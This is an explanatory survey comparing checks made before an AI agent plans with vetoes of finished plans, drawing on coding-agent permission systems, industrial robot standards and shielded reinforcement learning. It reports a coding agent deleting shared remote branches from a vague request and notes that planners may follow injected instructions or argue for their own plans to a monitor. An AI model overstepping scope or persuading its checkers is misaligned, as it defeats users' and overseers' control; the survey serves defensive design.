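# Authorizing AI Actions Before Planning versus Vetoing Finished Plans

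## What can be decided before a plan exists, and what only after?

An AI agent is a system in which a model, now usually a large language model, pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving a robot. Some of these actions do damage, so designers put checks between a person's request and its effects. A check can come before planning, when only the request exists, and decide whether the agent should take on the task or which tools it may use. It can also come after the agent has made a plan, and veto it. Builders of industrial machines and researchers in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error) face the same choice, and many systems use both kinds of check.

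A **gate** is a decision, made before any plan exists, about whether to take on the task or what the planner may use. A **filter** is a check on a finished plan or proposed action before execution, and it can veto or replace what it checks. The **planner** is the model or controller that turns a request into a plan or an action. The **checker** is the person, fixed rule or model that makes the decision at a gate or a filter. A checker can err by letting through a harmful task, plan or action (a **miss**) or by stopping a harmless one (a **false block**).

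### From request to action

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between a request and its effect in software agents. The system interprets the request as an internal goal, refines the goal into a plan, translates the plan into tool calls, and arrives at a concrete operation with all its parameters set, such as the amount and recipient or the file and server. A **tool call** is a model's structured request to run a named function with given parameters. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ), each drawn from the agent's tools and tied to the state of the world just before it runs.

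A gate runs before the planner, and a filter runs after it, checking either the whole plan or each action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, divide safeguards for robots and simulated household agents in the same way. Their perception-stage checks are gates, which inspect the instruction and the camera image before planning begins. Their other checks are filters. Planning-stage checks read the plan before any movement, and control-stage checks inspect each low-level action just before it runs. Wang and colleagues note that earlier intervention stops unsafe behaviour sooner, while later intervention has more concrete context to work with.

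Some safety measures neither authorize actions before planning nor veto finished plans. *TrustAgent* (2024), an early framework that split safety work into before, during and after planning, put safety regulations into the model's prompt while it was planning. That may well improve the plan, but it doesn't include a check that approves or rejects anything.

### What the request reveals

A case from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the difference. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Local branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, while remote branches are stored on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts the case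 from an internal incident log, gives three reasons for blocking the command: the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

At a gate, the checker would have had the user's identity, the four-word request, and the available tools, including any rights the agent held on the shared server. It could also have inspected the environment, as the robot checks do with camera images, and a careful checker could have listed every branch in the repository. It could not have known which branches the agent would choose, because the agent had not chosen yet.

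*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios on when agents should ask permission, uses the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder". An agent could obey by moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or by deleting it permanently. A check that approves or rejects the instruction alone must give both actions the same answer, however sophisticated it is, because nothing in the instruction distinguishes them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list which actions are off-limits and leave the agent to infer the scope from context.

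*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that consent to a broad tool or account before work begins is weak because nobody knows yet which calls will follow. The review relies on established security principles and does not measure how often early consent goes wrong, but its reasoning holds against any gate that merely approves a task.

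This argument holds less well against finer-grained gates. A gate can withhold permission to delete anything on the shared server, which prevents the agent from acting on the harmful reading of "clean up old branches", whatever it plans. A gate can also respond to what the request leaves out. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on 69 routine operations tasks, including deleting stale branches. It varied only the wording of the instructions and kept the environment, tools and correct action fixed. When the instruction named a unique target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. At the vaguest of four levels of wording, that figure was 8.6%, and the agent touched a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which it acted. None of the models is among today's strongest, and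 the agents ran with all confirmations switched off, so the percentages may not carry over to current products. The drop is still large enough to matter. A checker that has only the request cannot determine which branch the agent will delete, but it can detect that the request names none, and in these tests that alone predicted most of the errors.

### What the plan adds, and what it costs

At a filter, the checker has the delete command and the names of the branches that the pattern matched, so it can compare them with the user's words. It can also look up facts that there would have been no reason to look up at a gate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's checker now receives the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and learns whether an upload's destination is public or private. Those facts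 existed before the agent planned anything, but the checker couldn't tell which of them mattered until it saw the command.

How much a filter gains depends on where it is placed. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six positions, from a guard right beside the model to the service that finally carries out the operation. They find a recurring trade-off in which a check close to the model has rich context about the task but weak power to enforce its verdict, and a check close to the resource has the reverse. In the branch case, a guard beside the agent would have access to the instruction "clean up old branches". The server that stores the branches would be much harder to bypass, but its only information might be a valid account and a list of names to delete. Checks on single actions can also miss harmful combinations. Reading a sensitive file and sending an email may each be fine, but doing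 one after the other can leak the file's contents. Only a checker with the whole plan, or with a record of the earlier steps, can catch this.

A finished plan gives the checker more information, but that information comes from the planner. A planner that has made an error, been overzealous or followed an attacker's hidden instructions may produce a plan that looks better than it is, along with reasons for approving it. Anthropic therefore strips out the agent's own prose before its checking model reads the record, leaving the user's messages and the bare tool calls, so that a line such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" never reaches the checker. The planner still wrote the tool calls that remain, and stripping its prose can remove context the checker needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the checker cannot tell whether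 the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

A gate isn't exposed to this influence because the planner has produced nothing yet, but whoever writes the request can still word it to mislead.

Pochampally's measurements cast doubt on letting the planner stop itself instead of using a separate checker. Ten models judged proposed actions and then carried out tasks with tools in the same scenarios. All ten stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the gap may not reflect a failure to ask, because the models doing the tasks weren't shown the proposed action and could choose a milder one. Still, a model that would question an action when shown it may not pause when it reaches the same action during its own work.

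### A test for telling them apart

A check is a filter if it judges something the planner has already produced, and a gate if it runs before then. The easiest way to tell is to look at the checker's inputs. If they include a plan, a command or a tool call, the check is a filter, whatever its designers call it.

Names are a poor guide to whether a check comes before or after planning, especially in the 2026 literature, where "pre-action authorization" and similar terms are popular. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, defines pre-action authorization as a function of a tool call (with its name, parameters and context), the agent's credentials and a set of policy rules. The call already exists, so the check (the Open Agent Passport, in Uchibeke's version) is a filter. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, checks a decision that an AI system has already generated,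 complete with operation, target, scope and timing, although the question of whether it should be allowed "to exist as an executable event" sounds like one for a gate. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, places an "action authorization boundary" between an agent's reasoning and its execution, again to judge proposals that the agent has already formed. In all three papers, the check comes after planning and before execution. *SAGE* (2026) even uses the word "gate" for a check on robot steps that a language model has already written, such as placing an object into a closed container. Results for systems of this kind are evidence about filters and do not support deciding before planning.

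Policies written in advance cause a similar confusion. Suppose an administrator rules in January that agents may not delete remote branches, and in March an agent tries. If the rule removed the delete function from the agent's tools, the decision took effect before planning and was a gate. If the function stayed available and a program compares each call with the rule, the program is a filter applying an old decision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 permission systems, Michael and Roesner (2026) separate specifying a policy from enforcing it, which is the distinction needed here.

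The answer can also depend on the planner. Coding agents usually work step by step and seldom write a full plan first. In the usual loop, as Ji and colleagues describe it, the model proposes a command, the surrounding program runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) calls this implicit planning, in which the model picks each step in turn without writing a plan. In the branch case, the agent listed the branches before it composed the delete command. A check on the listing command is a filter for the listing but also a gate for the delete, which does not exist yet, and a refusal would leave the next round of planning without any branch names.

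A check can also be both a filter and a gate when one agent delegates work to another. Anthropic runs its checker at the moment of delegation, because the receiving agent treats the instruction as if it came from the user, and from then on the task looks fully authorized. The check is a filter on the message the delegating agent has written, and a gate for the receiving agent, which has not planned anything yet. The plan mode described in Anthropic's *permission modes* also combines the two. Claude Code explores the code and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit anything until the user approves. The approval is a filter on the plan, and it is also partly a gate because it sets how freely the agent may act in the next stage.

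The distinction still holds, but one has to specify which planner and which object it refers to. Approval of one object does not carry over to the next. For example, a user who approves a plan to "remove stale branches" has not yet approved deleting any particular branch. Wu and colleagues warn that an approval may cover an earlier version of an action and not the final one, so their checker judges the finished action rather than the plan or the request behind it.

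### Placement and mechanism

Where a check sits is one matter, and who or what does the checking is another. Wang and colleagues classify safeguards separately by phase of intervention and by decision mechanism, and Michael and Roesner find AI models, ordinary software and users all enforcing permissions at run time. Any of these can work at either point. For the branch request the possibilities look like this:

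| Checker | At a gate | At a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The user grants or withholds access to the shared server before work starts | The user reads the delete command and the branch names, then approves or refuses |
| Fixed rule | Coding agents never receive rights to delete on the shared server | Software rejects every command that deletes a remote branch |
| Model | A classifier flags the request because it names no branch | A classifier compares the command with what the user asked for |

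Arguments about a check's mechanism are often mistaken for arguments about its placement. The claim that gates are predictable while filters are open to persuasion usually compares a rule at a gate with a model at a filter. If the mechanisms are swapped, the claim reverses, because a model deciding which requests to accept is open to persuasion and a rule that matches commands against a list is not. The lack of branch names at a gate, by contrast, results from its placement and limits a person as much as a rule or a model. Uchibeke argues that Safiron, a rival system in which a trained model screens an agent's plans before execution, intervenes at the right point but is weak because a model's verdicts are not deterministic. This objection is to the mechanism, since a fixed rule in the same position would avoid it and moving the model to a gate would not.

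## What do robot and machine safety standards check before motion and during it?

Most safety checks on industrial robots are fixed rules applied through switches, sensors and safety circuits. The main standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. The first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), covers the robot itself. The second part (ISO, 2025) covers the complete "robot application", meaning the robot with its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding machinery. Both parts set conditions for starting the robot and limits on what it may do once it moves.

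### Before the robot may move

Suppose a worker has entered a fenced robot cell to clear a jam. Several conditions must hold before the robot can run again, and the first is that the door is closed. An **interlock** is a device or rule that prevents a machine from starting or continuing unless a condition holds, and ISO 14119 is the standard for interlocks on doors and other movable guards. Opening the door trips a switch that stops the robot. The robot cannot start while the door is open, and closing the door does not restart it. On machines that take a long time to stop, a lock also keeps the door shut until the danger has passed.

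Someone must next press a reset button and then give a separate start command. If the reset button is badly placed, a colleague might press it while the worker is still inside, or the worker might lean on it. To prevent the second danger, the current edition of ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), which covers where to put safeguards, requires designers to place reset and start controls out of reach of anyone inside the safeguarded space. If a whole person fits inside, designers must also add protection against an unexpected restart.

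*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, describes an accident that shows why a deliberate reset is needed. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signalled that the path was clear, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker. Automatic resumption is still allowed in one case, when sensors continuously monitor the space and confirm that nobody is in it, because the end of an alarm alone doesn't show that the space is empty.

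The mode selector determines which rules apply. In automatic mode, every safeguard is active, and workers stay outside if the cell is fenced. In manual mode, a trained person may stand beside the moving arm to program it, but the robot may not exceed 250 mm per second. That person must also hold an enabling device, a three-position switch that permits motion only in the middle position. The robot stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, since a startled person might do either. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's accident insurers on an earlier edition of the standard, calls for a lockable selector whose key can be removed in every position, or an equally safe access code. These rules address a real danger, since Swedish and Japanese studies cited by OSHA found that many robot accidents happened during programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation.

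Start interlocks and mode selection are gates. They check a door switch, a key position and a button press, none of which describes the motion the controller is about to compute. The task program usually exists already, but the interlock doesn't inspect it. Mode selection sets a maximum speed for whatever motion follows, so it resembles the finer-grained gates that withhold a tool from a software agent. The enabling device acts both before and during motion, because the programmer has to keep holding it.

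### While the robot moves

Once the robot is running, a safeguard that detects a person triggers a protective stop, which ends the dangerous motion. An emergency stop does much the same when someone presses a button. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a summary by Matthias Umbreit, who works on ISO's robotics committee, lists both as mandatory in the 2025 edition. By default, the protective stop must reach performance level d, which under ISO 13849-1 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. The emergency stop must reach level c, which means less than three per million hours. A designer may depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment.

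Robots that share space with people need safety checks with graded responses. Speed and separation monitoring tracks the distance between person and robot. OSHA describes some systems that slow the robot when someone enters an outer zone and stop it before contact is possible, and others that steer it away. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure. For this method, the standard distinguishes between hitting a body part that can move away and clamping one against something. It limits force, which matters most for broad contact, and pressure, which matters most for sharp edges. OSHA tells integrators, the firms that build a robot into a workplace, to measure force and pressure for each expected contact and to prevent contact with the face, temples and throat.

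These checks take little account of what the robot is meant to do. A light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, stops an arm whether it is moving closer to a person or about to move away. Limits on speed, force and position are more like filters because they compare the robot's behaviour with a fixed bound, but most of them measure motion already under way. They therefore catch faults that inspecting a plan could not reveal, such as a failing component that makes the arm speed up.

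### What checking time costs in distance

A machine takes time to stop, and a person approaching it keeps walking in the meantime. ISO 13855 converts that time into distance. In its simple form, from the 2010 edition, the formula is

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the point where a sensor detects someone and the hazard. K is the person's approach speed, T is the total time from detection until the machine is safe, and C is an added margin. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the 2024 edition replaces C with two terms:

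S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

D_DS is how far a hand or other body part can get past the safeguard before triggering it. Z covers factors specific to the installation, such as measurement error or brake wear. The part that depends on time is unchanged. K is 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm, and T is the sum of the safety circuit's response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance.

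Suppose a robot reaches a safe state 0.5 seconds after a scanner detects someone walking towards it at 1,600 mm/s. Leaving margins aside, the scanner must detect that person at least 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm from the hazard. Adding a check that takes 0.2 seconds increases the distance by 1,600 × 0.2 = 320 mm, to 1,120 mm. A language model that needs two seconds to judge the situation would add 3.2 metres.

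The check adds more distance if the hazard itself can move. The 2024 edition then includes a term for how far the hazard travels, part of which is its starting speed multiplied by T. A robot approaching at 1,000 mm/s covers another 200 mm during the extra 0.2 seconds, so the check adds 520 mm in total, before counting any acceleration. ISO 13855 applies only to people aged 14 and over, and its distances don't account for running, jumping or falling.

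The added distance applies only to a check that must finish between detecting a person and stopping the machine. A check that finishes before motion begins, whether it is a gate or a filter on a complete plan, delays the start but needs no extra floor space. Slow, thorough checks therefore belong before motion, and whatever reacts to a person stepping into the robot's path has to be fast.

### Why a veto needs a fallback

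When a checker rejects a command, a moving robot arm still has momentum, its gripper may be holding something, and gravity continues to act on both. A veto in a physical system therefore needs a **fallback action**, a known safe action that the system takes instead of the rejected one. The usual fallback for factory machines is to stop, and IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, distinguishes three stop categories, numbered 0 to 2. A robot maker's manual on ManualsLib describes categories 0 and 1, and OSHA describes category 2.

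| Stop category | What happens to the power | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path |
| 1 | Kept on until the robot has stopped, then cut | The arm brakes in a controlled way along its path |
| 2 | Kept on after the stop | The robot holds still under monitoring and can resume quickly |

A category 0 stop suits a fault in the control system because it doesn't rely on the controller to bring the arm to rest. Category 1 and 2 stops are gentler but need working drives. If the robot moves during the monitored standstill of a category 2 stop, an immediate stop follows.

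Stopping can itself cause harm. A gripper that loses power may drop its load, an arm that loses hydraulic pressure may fall on someone, and a walking robot falls over if its motors go slack. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 standards add a "normal stop", for use at the end of a shift for example, which should bring the machine to rest without unintentionally releasing the load. Both parts of ISO 10218 also have requirements on moving the arm without drive power, which can help to free a worker whose hand is clamped under a stopped robot.

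### Handing control to something simpler

When stopping isn't an adequate fallback, another controller has to take over. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture for such cases in the 1990s. A complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to a simpler, verified controller when the complex one is about to put the system in a state from which the simpler one could not recover.

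The timing of the handover follows from that last condition. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. In state x, the decision module accepts a command u only if every state the system could reach before the next check, after an interval Δ, lies inside R:

Reach(x, u, Δ) ⊆ R

The next state must be safe and must also leave the system a way to stay safe. An aircraft diving steeply ten metres above the ground has not crashed yet, but no manoeuvre can save it, so that state lies outside R. The separation distance in ISO 13855 follows the same logic, with stopping as the fallback. Beyond that distance the robot can stop in time, but closer in it may not. Extra checking time shrinks R by requiring the added 320 mm of separation.

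Aviation has standardized the idea as run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International published the standard, ASTM F3269, for drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021. A safety monitor observes a complex function, such as a learned controller, and a switch passes control to a recovery function when the aircraft approaches a set boundary. The recovery function might make the aircraft climb, circle, fly home or open a parachute. Engineers then focus verification on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, and need less proof about the complex function. A related system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

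Simplex and run-time assurance are filters that replace unsafe actions with safe ones, and they can protect against a planner that nobody understands. They depend on engineers defining the danger as a boundary in measurable quantities, such as height, speed or distance, and on a recovery that works from everywhere inside that boundary. This is feasible for preventing an aircraft from flying into the ground, but much harder for preventing a robot from handing a knife to the wrong person.

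### Robots planned by language models

Many of the physical checks, such as a door switch or a speed limit of 250 mm/s, work the same way on a robot whose plans come from a language model. The risk assessment behind them carries over less well. In its introduction to part 2, ISO says that no list could cover all the significant hazards of all robot applications. The same kind of application can carry different risks depending on whether the robot handles a hot metal bolt or a box of paper tissues. The standards therefore rely on an integrator to assess each application separately. OSHA recommends this even for two apparently identical robots in one plant, since one may stand next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

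ISO counts the task program as part of the application, so a language model that writes a new program for every request keeps changing the application that the integrator assessed. Force limits have the same problem, because contact pressure depends on the tool and the object, and the planner may now choose both. An integrator could add a gate that restricts the model to tools, objects and areas assessed in advance. That would preserve the logic of the standards but give up much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive. The standards help even less with household robots, because ISO 10218 excludes consumer products and places open to the public.

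Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that robots using foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) need separate safety layers outside the model. They argue for more than one layer because each available check misses some dangers. A physical safety filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular context, while a model that reasons about context is too slow to prevent a collision. They propose a monitoring layer that assesses risk and two points of intervention. A "decision gate" screens each plan and can reject it, request a new one or ask the user. An "action gate" checks the low-level commands and can alter them just before they reach the motors. Both gates are filters in the terms used here, because they inspect something that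 the robot's software has already produced.

The main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze while still holding the pan. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer defines a region around the child that the robot must stay out of. Its radius is 1.0 m for heat, whereas 0.3 m would be enough for an ordinary collision hazard. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can maintain that distance. The robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down farther away.

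The example is a good argument for choosing the fallback together with the veto. It doesn't show that the design would work, because the paper contains scenarios but no experiments. At the walking speed in ISO 13855, a person covers 1.0 m in about 0.6 seconds and 0.3 m in less than 0.2, and the robot would have to detect, decide and react within that time. A running child would leave it less time. The design also depends on the monitor recognizing that the pan is hot, because otherwise the action gate will maintain the wrong distance.

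Kim and colleagues argue that a robot needs checks outside its model, because training improves typical behaviour but leaves nothing to block the action when the model meets a situation unlike its training. They reject the alternative of relying on training the model to avoid dangerous plans, as developers already train chatbots to follow principles. The advantage of that approach is that a planner that never proposes the dangerous route needs no veto or fallback. Their argument is convincing as a case for some external check, a principle machine safety has long followed, but weaker as a case that their particular set of layers is "necessary". They acknowledge two problems with those layers. If the checker is itself a foundation model, it may share training data with the planner and make the same mistakes. It may also be slow, so they suggest that the action gate make cautious adjustments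 while the decision gate is still running. In addition, if each layer applies its own strictest test, the robot rejects good plans and stops unnecessarily.

### What European law will require

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Under the new regulation, software, including AI software, can be a safety component. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that makers of machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour must ensure that it logs safety-relevant decisions and that people can still intervene. The regulation also bars the control systems of such machinery from making it act beyond its defined task and movement space. This comes closest to a rule about planning, because the manufacturer must set the limits before the machine plans anything.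 A designer could enforce them with a gate, a filter or both.

Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour face a stricter conformity assessment, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). A learning system that decides when the robot must stop could fall into this category, but a language model that only writes plans would not.

The rules for AI in machinery are still incomplete. A 2026 amendment in the Digital Omnibus package removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act and moved the main technical requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls this a "two-year limbo" and objects that technical standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. According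 to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but must still assess risks against the current state of science and technology. The EU has officially recognized the 2025 robot standards since 7 September 2026, but under the outgoing directive.

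## With the same safety rule, does it matter whether the check comes before or after the choice?

In reinforcement learning, researchers can apply the same safety rule before or after the choice, which shows the effect of placement more clearly than machine safety, where different rules apply before and during motion. A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. It tries to earn as much reward as possible over time by learning, through trial and error, a policy that sets the probability of each action in each state.

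A robot that learns by trial and error normally has to crash before it learns to avoid crashing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues prevent this with a **shield**, a component that restricts the learning agent to actions verified as safe, both during and after training.

### Computing a shield

The designer of a shield supplies a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The specification uses a formal language called temporal logic to state exactly what must never happen. It can be a simple rule, such as "the tank never overflows", or one that involves time, such as "the valve stays open for at least three seconds once it opens". The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, but it must allow for anything the real environment might do.

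An algorithm combines the model and the specification into a game. In each round, the environment makes any move that the model permits, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the game reaches a state that violates the specification. To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the states that don't violate the specification. It removes those from which the agent can't guarantee staying inside the set, and repeats this until none are left to remove. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to a state in W.

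Because the removal is repeated, W leaves out states from which the system can no longer be kept safe, as does the set of recoverable states in the Simplex architecture. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car is heading for a cliff. W excludes every state in which the car is moving too fast to stop in time, so the shield has to slow the car well before the edge.

A second example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and in the worst case nothing flows out. The valve must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 3 × 2 = 6 litres before it can be closed. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

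Alshiekh and colleagues proved that, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, an agent with such a shield never violates the specification and always has at least one permitted action. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. Both proofs depend on the model, so if the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed.

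### One guarantee, two positions

The shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions to choose from at each step. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. The post-posed shield is a filter, and the preemptive shield is a gate, although an unusually fine-grained one that runs at every step and checks individual actions.

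Preemptive and post-posed shields give the same safety guarantee because both use the same region W, but the agent may behave differently. Suppose a robot's policy is to go forward with probability 0.5, left with 0.3, right with 0.1, and to stop with 0.1, but going forward is unsafe in its current position. A preemptive shield removes "forward" and scales up the other probabilities in proportion, so "left" becomes 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and "stop" becomes 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A post-posed shield that replaces "forward" with "stop" adds the whole 0.5 to "stop", raising its probability to 0.6.

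| What the shield does | Forward | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent's own policy) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Removes "forward" before the choice | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Replaces "forward" with "stop" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Replaces "forward" with a random safe action | 0 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Rejects "forward" and makes the agent draw again | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

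The last row matches the second because an agent that redraws from the same policy until it gets a safe action behaves exactly as if the check had come before the choice. The difference in the middle rows therefore comes from what the shield does after a veto, and the position of the check only limits what the shield can do. Alshiekh and colleagues describe another way to remove the difference, in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one. An agent that always takes its favourite action would then go left under either shield.

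### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 papers with hard safety guarantees and sorts the methods by how they change the agent's action. In its formulas, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The safety function φ(s, a) equals 1 if a check has verified the action as safe in that state, and 0 otherwise.

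**Masking** is the preemptive method. It sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and rescales the rest:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) × π(a|s) / Σ π(a′|s), summed over all verified actions a′

**Replacement** is post-posed. It keeps the agent's action a if φ(s, a) = 1 and otherwise executes ψ(s), a verified action that does not depend on what the agent proposed:

a_safe = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

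The function ψ can pick a verified action at random or call a failsafe controller, such as one that brakes.

**Projection**, also post-posed, executes the verified action closest to the one the agent proposed:

a_safe = the action â that minimizes dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

If a car's controller asks for 12 metres per second and anything up to 8 is safe, projection changes the request to 8, the closest safe value. This works for speeds and angles, but "left" and "stop" have no obvious distance between them. Projection also repeatedly pushes the agent to the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left few safe actions for the next step, and that small numerical errors could leave the optimization without a solution.

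The methods also require different amounts of checking. Masking a list of separate actions means checking every action in every state. Replacement checks the proposed action and, if it fails the check, needs to find only one safe alternative.

### What the experiments found

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five versions of common learning algorithms, repeated each training run with ten random seeds, and gave every method the same set of safe states. No shielded agent violated the safety specification on either task. On the drone task, the three unshielded algorithms that choose from a continuous range of actions had violation rates of 94% to 96% after training.

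Replacement, which here used a random safe action, performed best on average. On the pendulum, most of the trained agents' rewards were within a few hundredths of each other. The methods differed more on the drone, but their order depended on the algorithm. With PPO choosing from a fixed list of actions, the average reward was −0.13 for replacement, −0.25 for masking and −0.34 for projection, where closer to zero is better. With the TD3 algorithm, masking did best at −0.16, ahead of replacement at −0.19 and projection at −0.25.

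These results do not show that checking after the choice is better. Replacement and projection both check afterwards, yet replacement beat projection in both comparisons. Masking came between them in one and ahead of both in the other. Masking was also at a disadvantage with continuous actions. No method for it existed, so Krasowski and colleagues devised one that represents the safe actions as a box centred in the action space, which can exclude safe actions that don't fit. This limitation cannot explain the result with PPO's fixed list of actions, but rewards there varied so much between test episodes that the gap between replacement and masking may mean little.

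Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones on tasks that included controlling an oil pump and a voltage converter. In a cruise-control task, where a car must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it, the pre-shielded agent had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for the post-shielded one. Choosing replacement actions to minimize cost lowered the post-shielded agent's average only to 10,768, and the shield intervened more often.

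In that study, "pre" and "post" refer to when the shield was switched on relative to training. The pre-shield was active from the start of training, and the post-shield was switched on only after the agent had finished learning. An agent that trains without a shield may come to rely on actions that the shield later forbids. In the cruise-control task, it might learn to follow at a distance the shield does not allow, and the shield would then keep interrupting a policy that was trained without interruptions. The replacement agents in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues trained with their filter in place, so they could adapt to it.

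The two results are therefore compatible. Brorholt and colleagues show the value of training an agent with the check it will face later. They do not isolate the effect of the check's placement, because their pre-shielded agents differed from the others both in having the shield during training and in choosing from a list of safe actions instead of having their choices corrected. The benchmark comes closer to testing placement because it holds training time constant, and it shows no general advantage to checking first.

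Training with a filter, unlike masking, requires the designer to decide which action gets the reward when the agent chooses "forward" and the shield executes "stop". Crediting "forward" with the reward for stopping can teach the agent that "forward" is a good choice, which would make it dangerous to remove the shield later. The designer can instead penalize the agent for each vetoed choice. In the benchmark, this penalty improved rewards and reduced interventions for both replacement and projection. Alshiekh and colleagues had a less favourable result in a small maze with a moving opponent, where the agent found the best route only when it could submit three ranked actions and received no penalty. They warn that even with a penalty, the final policy may contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on.

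### Better fallbacks and easier tools

A shield that replaces every unsafe action with "stop" can keep a robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid, then put new obstacles on its usual route. With a shield that could only stop it, the agent halted in front of the obstacles and never reached the goal. Their predictive shield checks whether the agent's policy will remain safe over the next few steps. If it won't, the shield simulates safe alternatives within that window, updates a temporary copy of the agent's estimates of how good each action is, and uses the copy to choose the next move. Looking one step further ahead was enough to find a new route, but with a horizon of zero the agent went round in a loop.

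Looking ahead takes time. Computing each move took an average of 1.15 seconds with a one-step horizon and 1.76 seconds with a two-step horizon. Looking ahead also doesn't always help. In another maze, a door on the usual route stayed closed until the third time step. The plain shield made the agent wait at the door and then go through, which happened to be optimal, while the predictive shield with a one-step horizon needed about 6% more moves than the optimum. If the door had stayed closed much longer, waiting would have been the worse choice. The predictive shield still filters actions, but it also does some of the planning, which makes vetoing an action harder to distinguish from choosing one.

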